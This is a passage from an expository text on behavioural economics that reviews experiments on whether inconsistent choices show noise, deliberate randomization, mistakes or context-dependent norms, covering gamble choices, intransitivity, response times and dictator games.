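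The two models both give the burger a probability of one in 40 when the gap is ln 39, or roughly 3.7. At smaller gaps softmax gives it a higher probability than the tremble model does, and at larger gaps the softmax probability soon becomes far lower. At a gap of 10, it is about one in 22,000, while the tremble model still gives one in 40. Softmax is therefore a poor model of people who occasionally make serious slips. A single wrong tray can lower the estimated gap, or the estimated sensitivity of all her other choices, unless the analyst adds a tremble to the model. This matters for reward learning, where designers often use softmax. An analyst needs other evidence to justify treating the burger as a slip, such as whether she would take the choice back on being shown it.

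### The same question three times in a row

The three explanations predict different patterns when an experimenter repeats a question.

| Explanation | Where answers should vary | Three repetitions in a row | Paying for a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random utility | Mostly where the options are close | The same answer, if utilities hold still for a minute | Never, if she weighs utilities by probabilities |
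| Trembles | Equally in every question | An occasional stray answer | Only by accident |
| Deliberate randomization | Where each option has its own appeal | Varied answers | Sometimes |

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) used these differences to test the explanations on 80 students in Los Angeles. Each of the ten questions offered two gambles that paid tokens, worth five cents each, on the roll of a four-sided die. Three questions were easy because one gamble could never pay less than the other and might pay more, such as an even chance of 17 or 18 tokens against 17 for certain. Another three were easy for other reasons, such as 100 tokens for certain against a gamble that paid 20 on three faces of the die and 101 on the fourth. The other four were hard, for instance an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against a gamble that paid 32, 45, 45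 or 56.

In the first part of the session, the students answered each question three times, with the repeats far apart and unannounced. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and they knew from the instructions that this would happen. The computer picked only one round from the two parts to pay out, so students could not build a portfolio of gambles by varying their choices.

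Ninety per cent of students changed at least one answer when the repetitions of a question were far apart, and 71 per cent did so even when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the changes were in the hard questions. Between 33 and 51 per cent of students gave mixed answers to each hard question, compared with at most 6 per cent for any other question.

A uniform tremble cannot explain this. With a 5 per cent tremble, the chance of mixed answers over three repetitions is 3 × 0.025 × 0.975, or about 7 per cent, for every question. In the first part, the hard questions drew mixed answers 46 per cent of the time on average. To produce that figure, students would have had to pick the wrong gamble about 19 per cent of the time, in the easy questions as well as the hard ones.

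Agranov and Ortoleva also argue against random utility. Moods and information rarely change within seconds, so a student whose utilities shift with them should still give the same answer three times in a row. Students also don't seem to have thought the question through again, since their second and third answers to hard questions took a median of two seconds, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Of the students who varied their consecutive answers, 79 per cent said afterwards that they did so on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify. Of all students, 29 per cent gave up a token at least once to have the computer toss a coin for them. By this reasoning, only deliberate randomization fits the behaviour of the 61 per cent of students who varied their answers in both parts.

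The argument depends on utilities staying the same between consecutive questions. As Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge, a random utility model with a new shock every few seconds would also fit their data. Announcing three repetitions may also encourage people to vary their answers. One student wanted to "increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options", which makes more sense in a game that pays for every round than in one that pays for a single round. But confusion about the payment probably doesn't explain all of the variation. In a short follow-up, 26 students at the California Institute of Technology, most of whom probably knew probability theory, answered one hard question three times at ten times the stakes, and half of them varied their answers. So did 34 per cent of another group choosing between payments at different dates, and 42 per cent of a group dividing money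 between themselves and two others.

### How much of the variation comes from near-ties

Ordinary random utility models predict that people will be least consistent when two options are almost equally good. Agranov and Ortoleva found that the difference in expected utility explained little more of the inconsistency once they had separated hard questions from the rest. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, attribute this result to the experiment's design. The hard pairs all had small utility gaps and the easy pairs had large ones, with nothing in between, so classifying a pair as hard or easy already indicated the size of its gap.

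To check this, the researchers gave people 57 pairs of gambles. They used 20 of the pairs to estimate each person's utility function, then used that function to predict how consistent the person would be on the other 37. Those 37 included the seven pairs that the Los Angeles students had seen in a row. Most of the new pairs had intermediate gaps in utility between the two gambles. People were less consistent when the estimated gap was smaller. When the researchers analyzed only the seven old pairs, the effect of the gap disappeared and consistency again depended on the label.

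The same experiment directly tested whether people vary their answers to get a mixture they want. In a separate task, participants could choose to randomize openly at no cost. If someone wants x two thirds of the time, she should say so in this task and also pick x in about two thirds of the repeated choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the two proportions match.

They accept that some people like to randomize when offered the chance. In a second experiment they halved all the prizes, which narrows the gap between any two gambles, and people chose to toss a coin more often. In a third, with 221 participants, they varied the price of the coin toss. When participants had to pay for the toss, they chose it only 4.5 per cent of the time, and 165 of them never did. The other 56 paid at least once. They are a quarter of the sample, close to the 29 per cent in Los Angeles.

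The evidence for near-ties comes from repetitions with other questions in between, so it does not explain why 71 per cent varied their answers when the repetitions were consecutive. Both accounts can be right, each for its own conditions. A record of lunches eaten days apart is more like the spaced repetitions, so for an observer with such a record, the size of the utility gap seems the better guide.

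But consistency can't depend only on the size of the gap. An even chance of 17 or 18 tokens is worth only half a token more than 17 tokens for certain, a smaller difference in expected value than in three of the four hard questions. Yet only 6 per cent of students gave mixed answers to this question. A softmax model with a separate shock for each gamble would predict that students choose each option about half the time, unless the analyst assumed they had an implausibly strong preference for the extra half token. More likely, the students saw immediately that the gamble could not pay less than the certain 17 tokens. Consistent answers may therefore show that two options are easy to compare, rather than that someone strongly prefers one of them.

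### Cycles that might be noise

With fixed utilities, softmax never produces a cycle of majority choices. If someone chooses x over y more than half the time, and y over z more than half the time, then u(x) > u(y) > u(z), so they must also choose x over z more than half the time. Tversky looked for people who break this rule.

Tversky showed students five gambles on a spinner, labelled a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before, but its probability of winning was 1/24 higher, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. The students saw the prizes as numbers but the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. Tversky expected some students to choose by the prize when two gambles had similar odds, and by the odds when these were clearly different. Someone who does this will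 choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but also e over a.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of the pattern and kept eight. One of them chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time. By his test, five of the eight had significantly intransitive preferences. Another student described the expected rule almost exactly in an interview, and said he didn't think it would lead to contradictions.

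Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), object that majority choices can form a cycle even if the person has a perfectly good ranking every time she chooses. They imagine an academic adviser who lets a student pick two possible meeting places and chooses whichever is nearer. On Mondays she teaches beside the alumni centre, on Wednesdays beside the library and on Fridays near the coffee shop. Her rankings on the three days are

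- alumni centre, library, coffee shop
- library, coffee shop, alumni centre
- coffee shop, alumni centre, library.

Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time.

They therefore use a different test, which allows her ranking to change between choices but requires it to be transitive each time. Writing P(x, y) for the probability that she chooses x over y, this implies

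P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose a ranking gains one point for placing x above y, gains one for y above z, and loses one for x above z. A transitive ranking that places x above y and y above z must also place x above z, so no ranking, and no average of rankings, can score more than 1. The adviser scores 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 and passes. Someone who chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time, y over z 90 per cent and x over z 70 per cent scores 1.1 and fails, even though her majority choices are transitive.

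Six of Tversky's eight students broke at least one of these inequalities, but mostly by amounts that chance could explain. The student with the 15 per cent broke six, yet the p-value was still 0.34. Only one student failed clearly, at p = 0.01, and another was borderline, at p = 0.05. Even under Tversky's own definition of transitivity, Iverson and Falmagne found a significant violation in only one student when they corrected an error in his statistics in 1985.

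Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and adding two new sets of gambles. Each student chose 20 times from every pair. Only one student failed the test significantly, on two of the three sets. Two failures in 54 tests is about what chance would produce at the 5 per cent level. They conclude that most supposed cycles are noise, meaning that a mixture of ordinary rankings can account for them.

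Passing this test is weaker evidence for transitivity than it may seem. Five gambles can be ranked in 120 ways, and the model lets a person move among these rankings with any probabilities. In simulations the test detected 77 per cent of departures from the model, but those departures were in arbitrary directions, and the test might detect the pattern Tversky predicted less often. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that some mixture of intransitive preferences could fit the same data.

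Later researchers have disagreed about whether Tversky's pattern replicates. *Risky decision making*, an article on intransitivity, states that recent attempts did not reproduce it. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, say that several studies have. They reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications with models that can generate cycles, including one in which the person weighs the difference in prizes against the difference in odds. For two thirds of the participants for whom such a model made a prediction, the best-fitting model predicted intransitive majority choices and fitted well. In their review of earlier analyses, they also report strong evidence against the mixture of transitive rankings for about a quarter of participants across the studies.

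The disagreement is partly over what counts as a failure. Regenwetter and colleagues test whether a person with transitive rankings could have violated the inequalities by chance, and usually they could have. Ranyard and colleagues compare several models and find that an intransitive one fits best for a sizeable minority of people. In Tversky's experiment, the majority choices of six students formed cycles, and both kinds of model fitted the choices of five of them. So 20 repetitions were often too few to tell which kind of model described a particular person, though a minority probably do follow something like Tversky's rule.

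The answer affects how an observer should respond to a cycle in someone's choices. If the person is like the adviser, the observer should find out where she is teaching, because she has a clear ranking each day and the cycle appears only when her choices are averaged across days. If she follows Tversky's rule, she has no ranking on any day, and her choice depends on which two gambles she is offered.

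### What response times add

Softmax lets an observer infer how a person ranks options from how often they choose each one, because it assumes a shape for the distribution of the random shocks to utility. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that without some such assumption, choice frequencies do not reveal even which of two options a person prefers, meaning which has the higher utility on average.

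Suppose the woman usually likes salad more than a burger by 1 unit of utility, but one day in ten she has a craving and likes the burger more by 20. She buys salad 90 per cent of the time, but salad's average advantage is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 units, which means she prefers burgers on average. Someone who had to order her the same lunch every day would do better to order burgers. Her receipts could equally belong to a woman who prefers salad on average, because they show which dish she preferred each day but not by how much.

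If the shocks were symmetric around zero, the option chosen more often would always have the higher average utility. But symmetry can fail in ordinary models. In an example from the 2018 working-paper version, a person chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20 units. Her attitude to risk varies evenly over a range, and she takes the safe option 60 per cent of the time. The gamble still has the higher average utility because she values it so highly on the days when she is most willing to take risks. Calculating this average requires a common scale for her utilities on different days, which her choices do not provide.

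Response times can help show how strong a preference is, because people tend to choose faster when one option is much better. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, describe this as a basic property of models in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by enough. The evidence reaches that point sooner when the difference in utility is large. In the woman's case, the observer would notice that she decides quickly on the rare occasions when she chooses a burger, but takes longer when she chooses a salad.

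Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer turn this into a precise condition. Let p be the probability that she chooses x over y, let Fₓ(t) be the share of her x choices that take no longer than t, and let F_y(t) be the same for y. Her choices reveal that x has at least as high an average utility as y if

p · Fₓ(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_y(t) for every time t.

The condition requires that, within every time limit, the person chose x at least as often as y. If she also chose x strictly more often within at least one time limit, x has a strictly higher average utility than y.

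Let v be the momentary utility of x minus that of y. Since larger gaps give faster choices, she chooses x within time t exactly when v is at least a threshold k that depends on t, and chooses y within time t exactly when v is at most −k. As t varies over all possible times, k varies over all possible gaps. The condition therefore means that P(v ≥ k) is at least P(v ≤ −k) for every positive k. The average of v equals the integral of P(v ≥ k) − P(v ≤ −k) over all positive k, so it cannot be negative.

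The observer does not need to know how quickly response times fall as the gap grows, or anything about the shape of the shocks beyond their averaging zero and leaving no gaps in the range of v. What he does need is

- a choice between two options, each of which she sometimes picks
- a response time that depends on the size of the momentary gap, whichever option is ahead
- a shorter time whenever that gap is larger.

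The condition can only confirm a strict preference for the option she chooses more often, because that option is always ahead when the time limit is long enough. In the cravings example, burgers are ahead at short time limits and salads at long ones, so the observer can't tell which she prefers, but this is at least better than concluding that she prefers salad.

If the observer assumes symmetric shocks, response times also reveal preferences between options he has never seen her compare. Suppose she chooses salad over soup 80 per cent of the time, and the gap between them, v, averages m. By symmetry, v is above 2m as often as it is below zero, which is 20 per cent of the time. Larger gaps produce faster choices, so these are the fastest quarter of her salad choices (0.2/0.8 = 0.25), and the cutoff time for that quarter corresponds to a gap of exactly 2m. If she chooses salad over a burger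 90 per cent of the time, the same reasoning gives the cutoff for the fastest ninth (0.1/0.9 = 0.11). Suppose the first cutoff is three seconds and the second is two. Then salad is less far above soup than above a burger, so she prefers soup to burgers. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) have since applied response times to other kinds of two-way answers, including a test of whether extra income adds less and less to happiness.

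The Los Angeles experiment gives some support to the assumption that response time depends on the utility gap. Students took an average of 14.3 seconds to answer a hard question the first time they saw it, and 4.8 seconds for an easy one. But they took only 6.5 seconds on the three questions in which one gamble could never do worse than the other, although two of these had small differences in value. A shorter time on one question than on another may therefore reflect an easier comparison rather than a larger utility gap. Times from the consecutive repetitions are even less suitable for estimating the gap, because students who had already decided to vary their answers clicked through hard questions in about two seconds, whatever they thought of the gambles.

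Slips are a problem even within a single question. If the woman picks up a burger by mistake without looking, she does it faster than she has ever chosen a salad. This puts burgers ahead at the shortest time limit, so the condition fails no matter how many salads she buys later.

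## Experiments on whether unusual choices are mistakes

If the woman in the canteen took her burger by mistake, she should want to swap it when someone points out the mistake. Economists have run experiments on the same principle, showing people which of their choices break a rule of consistent choice and letting them choose again.

### Endorsing a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a widely cited version with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University (*When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022). They call a choice a mistake if the person would change it after understanding which rule it breaks.

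Participants first saw a series of rules for choosing between gambles and said whether they wanted each rule to choose for them. The screen showed the gambles as coloured circles, without prizes or odds, so participants had to judge each rule in general. If a dice roll later picked a rule for payment, participants who had endorsed it got the gamble it prescribed, and the others chose for themselves. Participants who thought a rule was right only some of the time therefore had a reason to turn it down.

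Next, they answered 33 questions about actual gambles, taken from earlier studies in which many people had broken the rules. Finally, the computer showed each participant every case in which her choices conflicted with a rule she had endorsed. In one example, black gives a 20 per cent chance of $10, grey a 40 per cent chance of $6, and white a 20 per cent chance of $7. A participant picks black from all three, but grey when white is not on offer. White is a worse version of black, so it is hard to see why removing it should make grey more attractive. The participant could change either choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

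| Rule | Endorsed it | Conflicts | Changed gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives: removing an option you did not choose makes no difference | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chance of beating any given sum | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
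| Independence: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble makes no difference | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that both gambles share makes no difference | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency: choose the same way each time | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | about 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

In the few remaining conflicts, participants changed both the rule and the gambles, or changed the gambles in a way that still broke the rule.

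When participants resolved a conflict, they usually did so in favour of the rule, so Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes. The conflicts that participants left unresolved are harder to interpret, because some people may have been tired. Participants left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40 per cent at the last, though chance could explain that difference. In another version of the experiment, with more conflicts to go through, the share rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

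Endorsing a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Participants broke rules they had endorsed in 30 per cent of the relevant questions and rules they had not endorsed in 24 per cent. An observer who saw only the gambles they chose could not have told which participants wanted to follow the rules.

### Whether people revise to look consistent

A participant who is shown her own contradiction may change her answer because she thinks the experimenter expects it. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for instance, is that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. There is no good reason to follow such a rule, so revisions that fit one suggest how much pressure and confusion contribute to revisions in general.

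On average, only 11 per cent of participants endorsed an opposite rule. When their choices conflicted with one they had endorsed, they changed their gambles to fit it 20 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the sensible rules, and dropped it 35 per cent of the time. But people who endorse absurd rules may be unusually careless or eager to please, so Nielsen and Rehbeck looked separately at people who had endorsed both a rule and its opposite. These participants changed their gambles to fit the sensible rule in 40 per cent of conflicts and to fit the absurd one in 19 per cent. The content of the rule clearly mattered to them, but they still revised about half as often for the absurd rule as for the sensible one, even though it gave them no good reason to.

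The comparison with the control rule is less favourable for independence. In an online study with 500 people, participants changed their gambles to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite, the control rule, also in 31 per cent. So there is no sign that they revised because independence itself appealed to them. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their gambles to fit independence in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often. This could mean that less reflective people deferred to the rule, although Nielsen and Rehbeck also suggest that some people use rules to settle choices they find difficult. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had troubled them most.

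In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices between retirement investments, and showed the same investments in several ways. For example, a student might see a two-stage gamble on one screen and a single gamble with the same overall odds on another. The researchers later showed students their inconsistent answers side by side and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought they were not could change either answer. The researchers also showed students some pairs of answers that were already consistent. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the 596 students repeated the procedure.

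The returning students revised 46.0 per cent of the inconsistent pairs but only 1.9 per cent of the consistent ones. By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies in their answers had fallen from an initial 22.4 per cent to 8.4 per cent. The share of possible intransitivities fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

The 1.9 per cent figure shows that students did not change their answers merely because someone asked about them. It does not rule out pressure to look consistent, because those pairs looked consistent already. The one rule that students kept breaking is better evidence against that explanation. They chose between two investments shown on their own, then between the same two with greyed-out branches that showed what could have happened but had not. In one version, the choice was between a safe $72,000 a year and a gamble on $108,000 or $52,000, and the greyed-out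 part showed that with better luck the safe option would have been $150,000. According to expected utility theory, in which people weigh utilities by their probabilities, the greyed-out part should make no difference. But Benjamin and colleagues found no fall in these inconsistencies over repeated rounds in both sessions. The students may have cared about what they had missed. They were under the same pressure to look consistent as with the other rules, so that pressure probably doesn't explain all of the revisions elsewhere.

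### Which rules people stand by

Researchers have disagreed about whether it is reasonable to break such rules since the 1950s, when the French economist Maurice Allais showed the American statistician Leonard Savage two pairs of gambles. Savage's choices broke his own *sure-thing principle*, which says that a person should ignore any part of the outcome that is the same whichever gamble she picks. Savage then changed his mind and wrote that he had corrected an error, while Allais thought breaking the principle was reasonable.

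Humphrey and Kruse tested both arguments on 147 students. Those who had broken the principle read Savage's argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. They all then chose again, knowing that any of their choices might determine their pay. The share who broke the principle was about 41 per cent both before and after the reading. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 students who read it, but half of these had been breaking the principle in the opposite way to the one Allais defended. Of the 61 students who broke it after the reading, 50 did so in Allais's way. Violations of the kind Allais defended therefore became more common, while the opposite kind, which neither argument supported, became less common.

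Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, find a similar difference between rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. The original analysis mostly pooled the six rules and treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people. When Bayle and colleagues corrected for this and analysed each rule separately, participants were significantly more likely to revise in favour of the rule than of its opposite for only two of them, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

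They then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people online. Participants who had endorsed and broken the rule corrected an average of 21 per cent of their violations, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite rule. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. The effect seems real, but much smaller than it first appeared. Online participants may have paid less attention, since 51 per cent endorsed the absurd rule, compared with 12 per cent in the laboratory.

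Bayle and colleagues say they found no evidence that people treat violations of the other four rules as mistakes, but some of these comparisons used very little data. Participants corrected 79 per cent of their conflicts with the consistency rule, the highest figure for any rule, but there were only seven conflicts with its opposite to compare them with. Bayle and colleagues also suggest both that people reject independence and that they fail to see when they have broken it because the rule is complicated. These explanations are hard to reconcile, because someone who doesn't see the conflict hasn't rejected the rule.

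Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better by comparison. They left out the absurd rules and called the remaining ones "choice assistants". They also used gambles in which someone might have a reason to break the rules, such as this pair, where a random number between 1 and 100 decides which column pays out.

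| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30. The first has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and the second has a 38 per cent chance, so the first dominates. But someone who picks the first has a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing when the second would have paid €30. They may choose the second to avoid regretting that outcome.

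The main experiment had 237 participants in Bonn. They endorsed dominance 83 per cent of the time and transitivity 68 per cent, but consistency only 54 per cent and branch independence 40 per cent. Everyone could then revise their answers, including those who had not endorsed a rule or had not broken it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and as intentional if the participant ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. By this standard, about 70 per cent of the clear cases were intentional. They report that 52 per cent of the people they could classify broke at least one rule intentionally and none by mistake. But they could classify fewer than half of their participants, so this is about 23 per cent of the whole group.

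Part of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck is about whom to count, because their earlier study looked only at people who had endorsed the rule they broke. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the share of violations that were intentional fell from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 per cent for dominance. The narrower group is enough to find out whether people who already accept a rule regard their violations as errors, but finding out how many violations people would stand by requires counting everyone.

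Herweg and colleagues also define the two categories in a way that favours intention. A violation counted as a "mistake" only if the participant went back and changed a gamble. Someone who had never endorsed the rule could count as breaking it intentionally if she left all her answers alone, even if she did so because she was tired or had not understood. In 29 per cent of the intentional cases, the participant had endorsed the rule and then dropped it. These cases are much stronger evidence of a considered rejection than the other 71 per cent.

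An observer has some grounds for discounting cycles and choices that change with an irrelevant option, because people who accept the rule they broke often correct these choices when they notice the violation. The case for correcting choices that break independence or seem to avoid regret is much weaker. Even when choices violate transitivity, asking the person would be safer than correcting her choices for her.

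### Taking the risk out of a gamble

Asking people to reconsider does not help much if they cannot see what was wrong with their first answer. Another way to look for mistakes is to remove the feature the preference is supposed to be about and see whether people behave differently.

Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) tests whether unusual valuations of gambles are mistakes. People tend to value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90 per cent chance at less than its average of $22.50. Economists often explain this by saying people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Oprea paired each gamble with a riskless "mirror". The mirror of a 10 per cent chance of $25 pays 10 per cent of $25 for certain. This is $2.50 described awkwardly, so no attitude to risk could make it worth more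 or less.

Oprea found that people valued the mirrors much as they valued the gambles, overvaluing them when the percentage was small and undervaluing them when it was large. He concludes that much of the usual pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. If he is right, an observer who infers from someone's lottery tickets that she likes long shots may be mistaking an error in valuing the tickets for a preference.

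Banki and co-authors reanalysed his data and pointed out that 75 per cent of the participants had failed comprehension questions. Someone who mistakes a mirror for a gamble will give both the same value, but this doesn't show why she values gambles as she does. Among participants who answered the questions correctly, the typical valuation of a mirror was close to its true value, while the usual pattern remained for gambles.

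Oprea replied that the means still show the pattern. The median can be correct even if a sizeable minority make large errors. If seven people value the $2.50 mirror at $2.50 and three value it at $10, the median is $2.50 but the mean is $4.75. But the mean can also mislead, because someone can undervalue this mirror by at most $2.50 and overvalue it by as much as $22.50. If a few people answer at random between $0 and $25, they will raise the mean for small percentages and lower it for large ones, which is the pattern in question. The means therefore show that some people made errors, but not that they systematically misjudged value.

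The finding also doesn't establish the conclusion, because people could give a gamble and a mirror the same value for different reasons. A person might value the gamble at $5 because she enjoys a long shot, and the mirror at $5 because she can't be bothered to work it out. Oprea also found that people who misvalued the mirrors tended to misvalue the gambles in the same way, which makes a common cause more likely. But that cause could as easily be a misunderstanding of the instructions as the difficulty of the sums.

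In one of their additional tests, Herweg and colleagues kept the risk but changed the display. They showed another 112 people the same gambles with the prizes listed in order of size next to their probabilities. Nobody violated dominance, compared with 52 per cent of people in the main experiment. This suggests that many of the earlier violations were errors of calculation, because the list makes it easy to see that the first gamble in the pair above has a better chance of €9 and the same chance of €30. But the list doesn't show that the second gamble can pay €30 when the first pays nothing, so it removes the reason for regret as well as the difficulty of comparing the gambles. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to make the comparison easy while still showing participants what they might miss.

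### Whether there is a true preference to recover

All of these experiments raise the question of what a person would choose without the error. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that economists who "purify" choices by removing errors assume that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts the person's choices. Removing the distortions would then reveal the person's true preferences. Infante and colleagues object that there is no evidence for such an agent. Psychologists can describe how people make choices, but they have not found a separate process that would produce consistent preferences if nothing interfered.

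Their example is a cafeteria customer who picks whichever dessert is most prominently displayed. Even if he had perfect attention, memory and reasoning, it would still be unclear whether he would choose cake or fruit. Finding the cake more tempting when it is at the front is not a mistake of fact or logic, and better reasoning would not tell him whether his desire for cake or his desire for fruit is the real one. An economist who calls either desire an error needs some other reason, such as a belief that fruit is better for him.

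The best reply is that an economist can talk about error-free preferences without claiming that they already exist in someone's head. Benjamin and colleagues take this view from Hausman, who treats such preferences as an account of what matters most to a real person, which she can accept or dispute. The account is useful only if economists can check it against her behaviour, and Benjamin and colleagues offer their reconsideration procedure as one way to do this. When a student sees that she ranked the same two investments in opposite ways, says that she made a mistake and changes one answer, the economist is relying on her judgement and doesn't need to assume an inner agent.

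This seems a good answer for slips and misunderstandings, but it works only if the person can judge better the second time. Benjamin and colleagues accept that this is not always true. Someone who planned to eat salad may change her mind at the counter because the burgers smell good, and her revised choice may be further from what she wants on reflection. They make the claim mainly for abstract choices that people consider calmly.

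The reply also depends on the person being willing to call some of her choices mistakes. Suppose the woman in the canteen takes whichever of salad or burgers is at the front of the counter. If a friend shows her the receipts and she says most of the burgers were mistakes, the friend should bring her salad. But if she says she was happy with both, her answer gives the friend no reason to treat either as her true preference.

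## Economic experiments that change the setting of a choice

If the woman in the canteen is happy with whichever dish is at the front of the counter, an observer will learn little by asking her which she prefers. The observer could instead move the dishes and see how her choices change. Economists have studied generosity in a similar way, by changing what else people can do when they have a chance to give.

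### Giving when taking is allowed

In the *dictator game*, an experimenter hands one person some money and asks how much, if any, she wants to pass to a stranger, who has no say. She gains nothing by giving, yet usually more than 60 per cent of people give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. Many economists took this as evidence that people care about other people's incomes or dislike inequality.

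Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, let dictators take money as well as give it. In one version they could give up to seven units or take up to two. He found that the option of taking could reverse their generosity. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, extended the design with students at the University of Maryland. Dictators and recipients sat in separate rooms and never met. In the first three treatments, everyone received $5 and each dictator received another $5. In the fourth, dictators earned $10 and recipients $5 by first sorting mail for a charity for half an hour.

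| Treatment | What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Small take | Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Large take | Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Earned money | Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

A fixed taste for equality or for the other person's income can't easily explain the drop from 71 to 10 per cent. Take the simplest form of a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which a dictator who is ahead values her own money but loses β for every dollar of her lead. If she gives g dollars, she has 10 − g and the recipient has 5 + g, so her utility is

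(10 − g) − β(5 − 2g) = 10 − 5β + (2β − 1)g.

If β is above ½, her utility rises as she gives, until both have the same amount, so she gives $2.50 whether or not she is also allowed to take. If β is below ½, she gives nothing in the baseline and takes as much as she can in the other treatments. So the share who give equals the share with β above ½, and adding an option to take cannot change it.

The same is true of any dictator whose utility rises to a single peak and then falls. A more unusual ranking could explain some of the change. Someone who likes taking $1 best, giving $1 next and doing neither least would give in the baseline and take in the second treatment without contradicting herself. But no fixed ranking can explain a dictator who gives in the baseline and then neither gives nor takes in the second treatment, because giving nothing was also an option in the baseline. The median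 transfer in the small-take treatment was zero. List can't identify an individual who contradicted herself, because each student played only one version. His baseline group was also small, at 24 people, but its results were typical of dictator games, so he is unlikely to have drawn an unusually generous group by chance.

### An artefact or a norm

Bardsley concludes that gifts in the dictator game do not reveal a concern for others independent of the environment, and may be an artefact of the experiment. Students might give because they have worked out that the game would be pointless otherwise.

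List thinks social norms are a more promising explanation. A person in authority has given the dictator some money and asked whether she would like to share it, so giving nothing is the most selfish choice she can make. Once she is allowed to take $1, she can keep all her own money without making the most selfish choice. Like the dinner guest who leaves the last apple, she is responding to what an option means given the alternatives. She might also infer from being allowed to take money that the recipient's money is partly hers.

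The earned-money treatment gives some support to the explanation from norms. Dictators had the same options as in the large-take treatment, so if they were taking hints only from the range of options, they should have behaved the same way. But the median dictator took $4.50 in the large-take treatment, while only 13 of 47 took any money when the recipients had worked for it, and 66 per cent neither gave nor took. A norm against taking other people's earnings would produce this difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because making people work for the money could itself be a hint from the experimenter.

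If people do follow norms, the observer could treat this as a preference by including "I was not the selfish one" in the outcome, as long as doing so predicts something new. List suggests treating selfishness as having a moral cost. If that cost is $3 to a dictator however much she takes, she won't take $1 but will take $5. Nearly twice as many dictators took $5 in the large-take treatment as took $1 in the small-take one, as we would expect if this cost differs from person to person.

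It is less clear whether people would pay this cost if nobody could find out. List cites earlier work in which anonymous dictators who read neutrally worded instructions behaved almost entirely selfishly. He suspects that nearly everyone would take the full $5 under those conditions. If so, many dictators care more about how they look to the experimenter than about the norm itself, and someone dividing money on their behalf would learn very little from their gifts about how much they want the stranger to have.

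### Letting people avoid the request

A gift made face to face is similarly ambiguous. The donor may like giving to the charity, or she may dislike saying no to the person asking. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, separated these motives by telling some people in advance when a fundraiser would visit.

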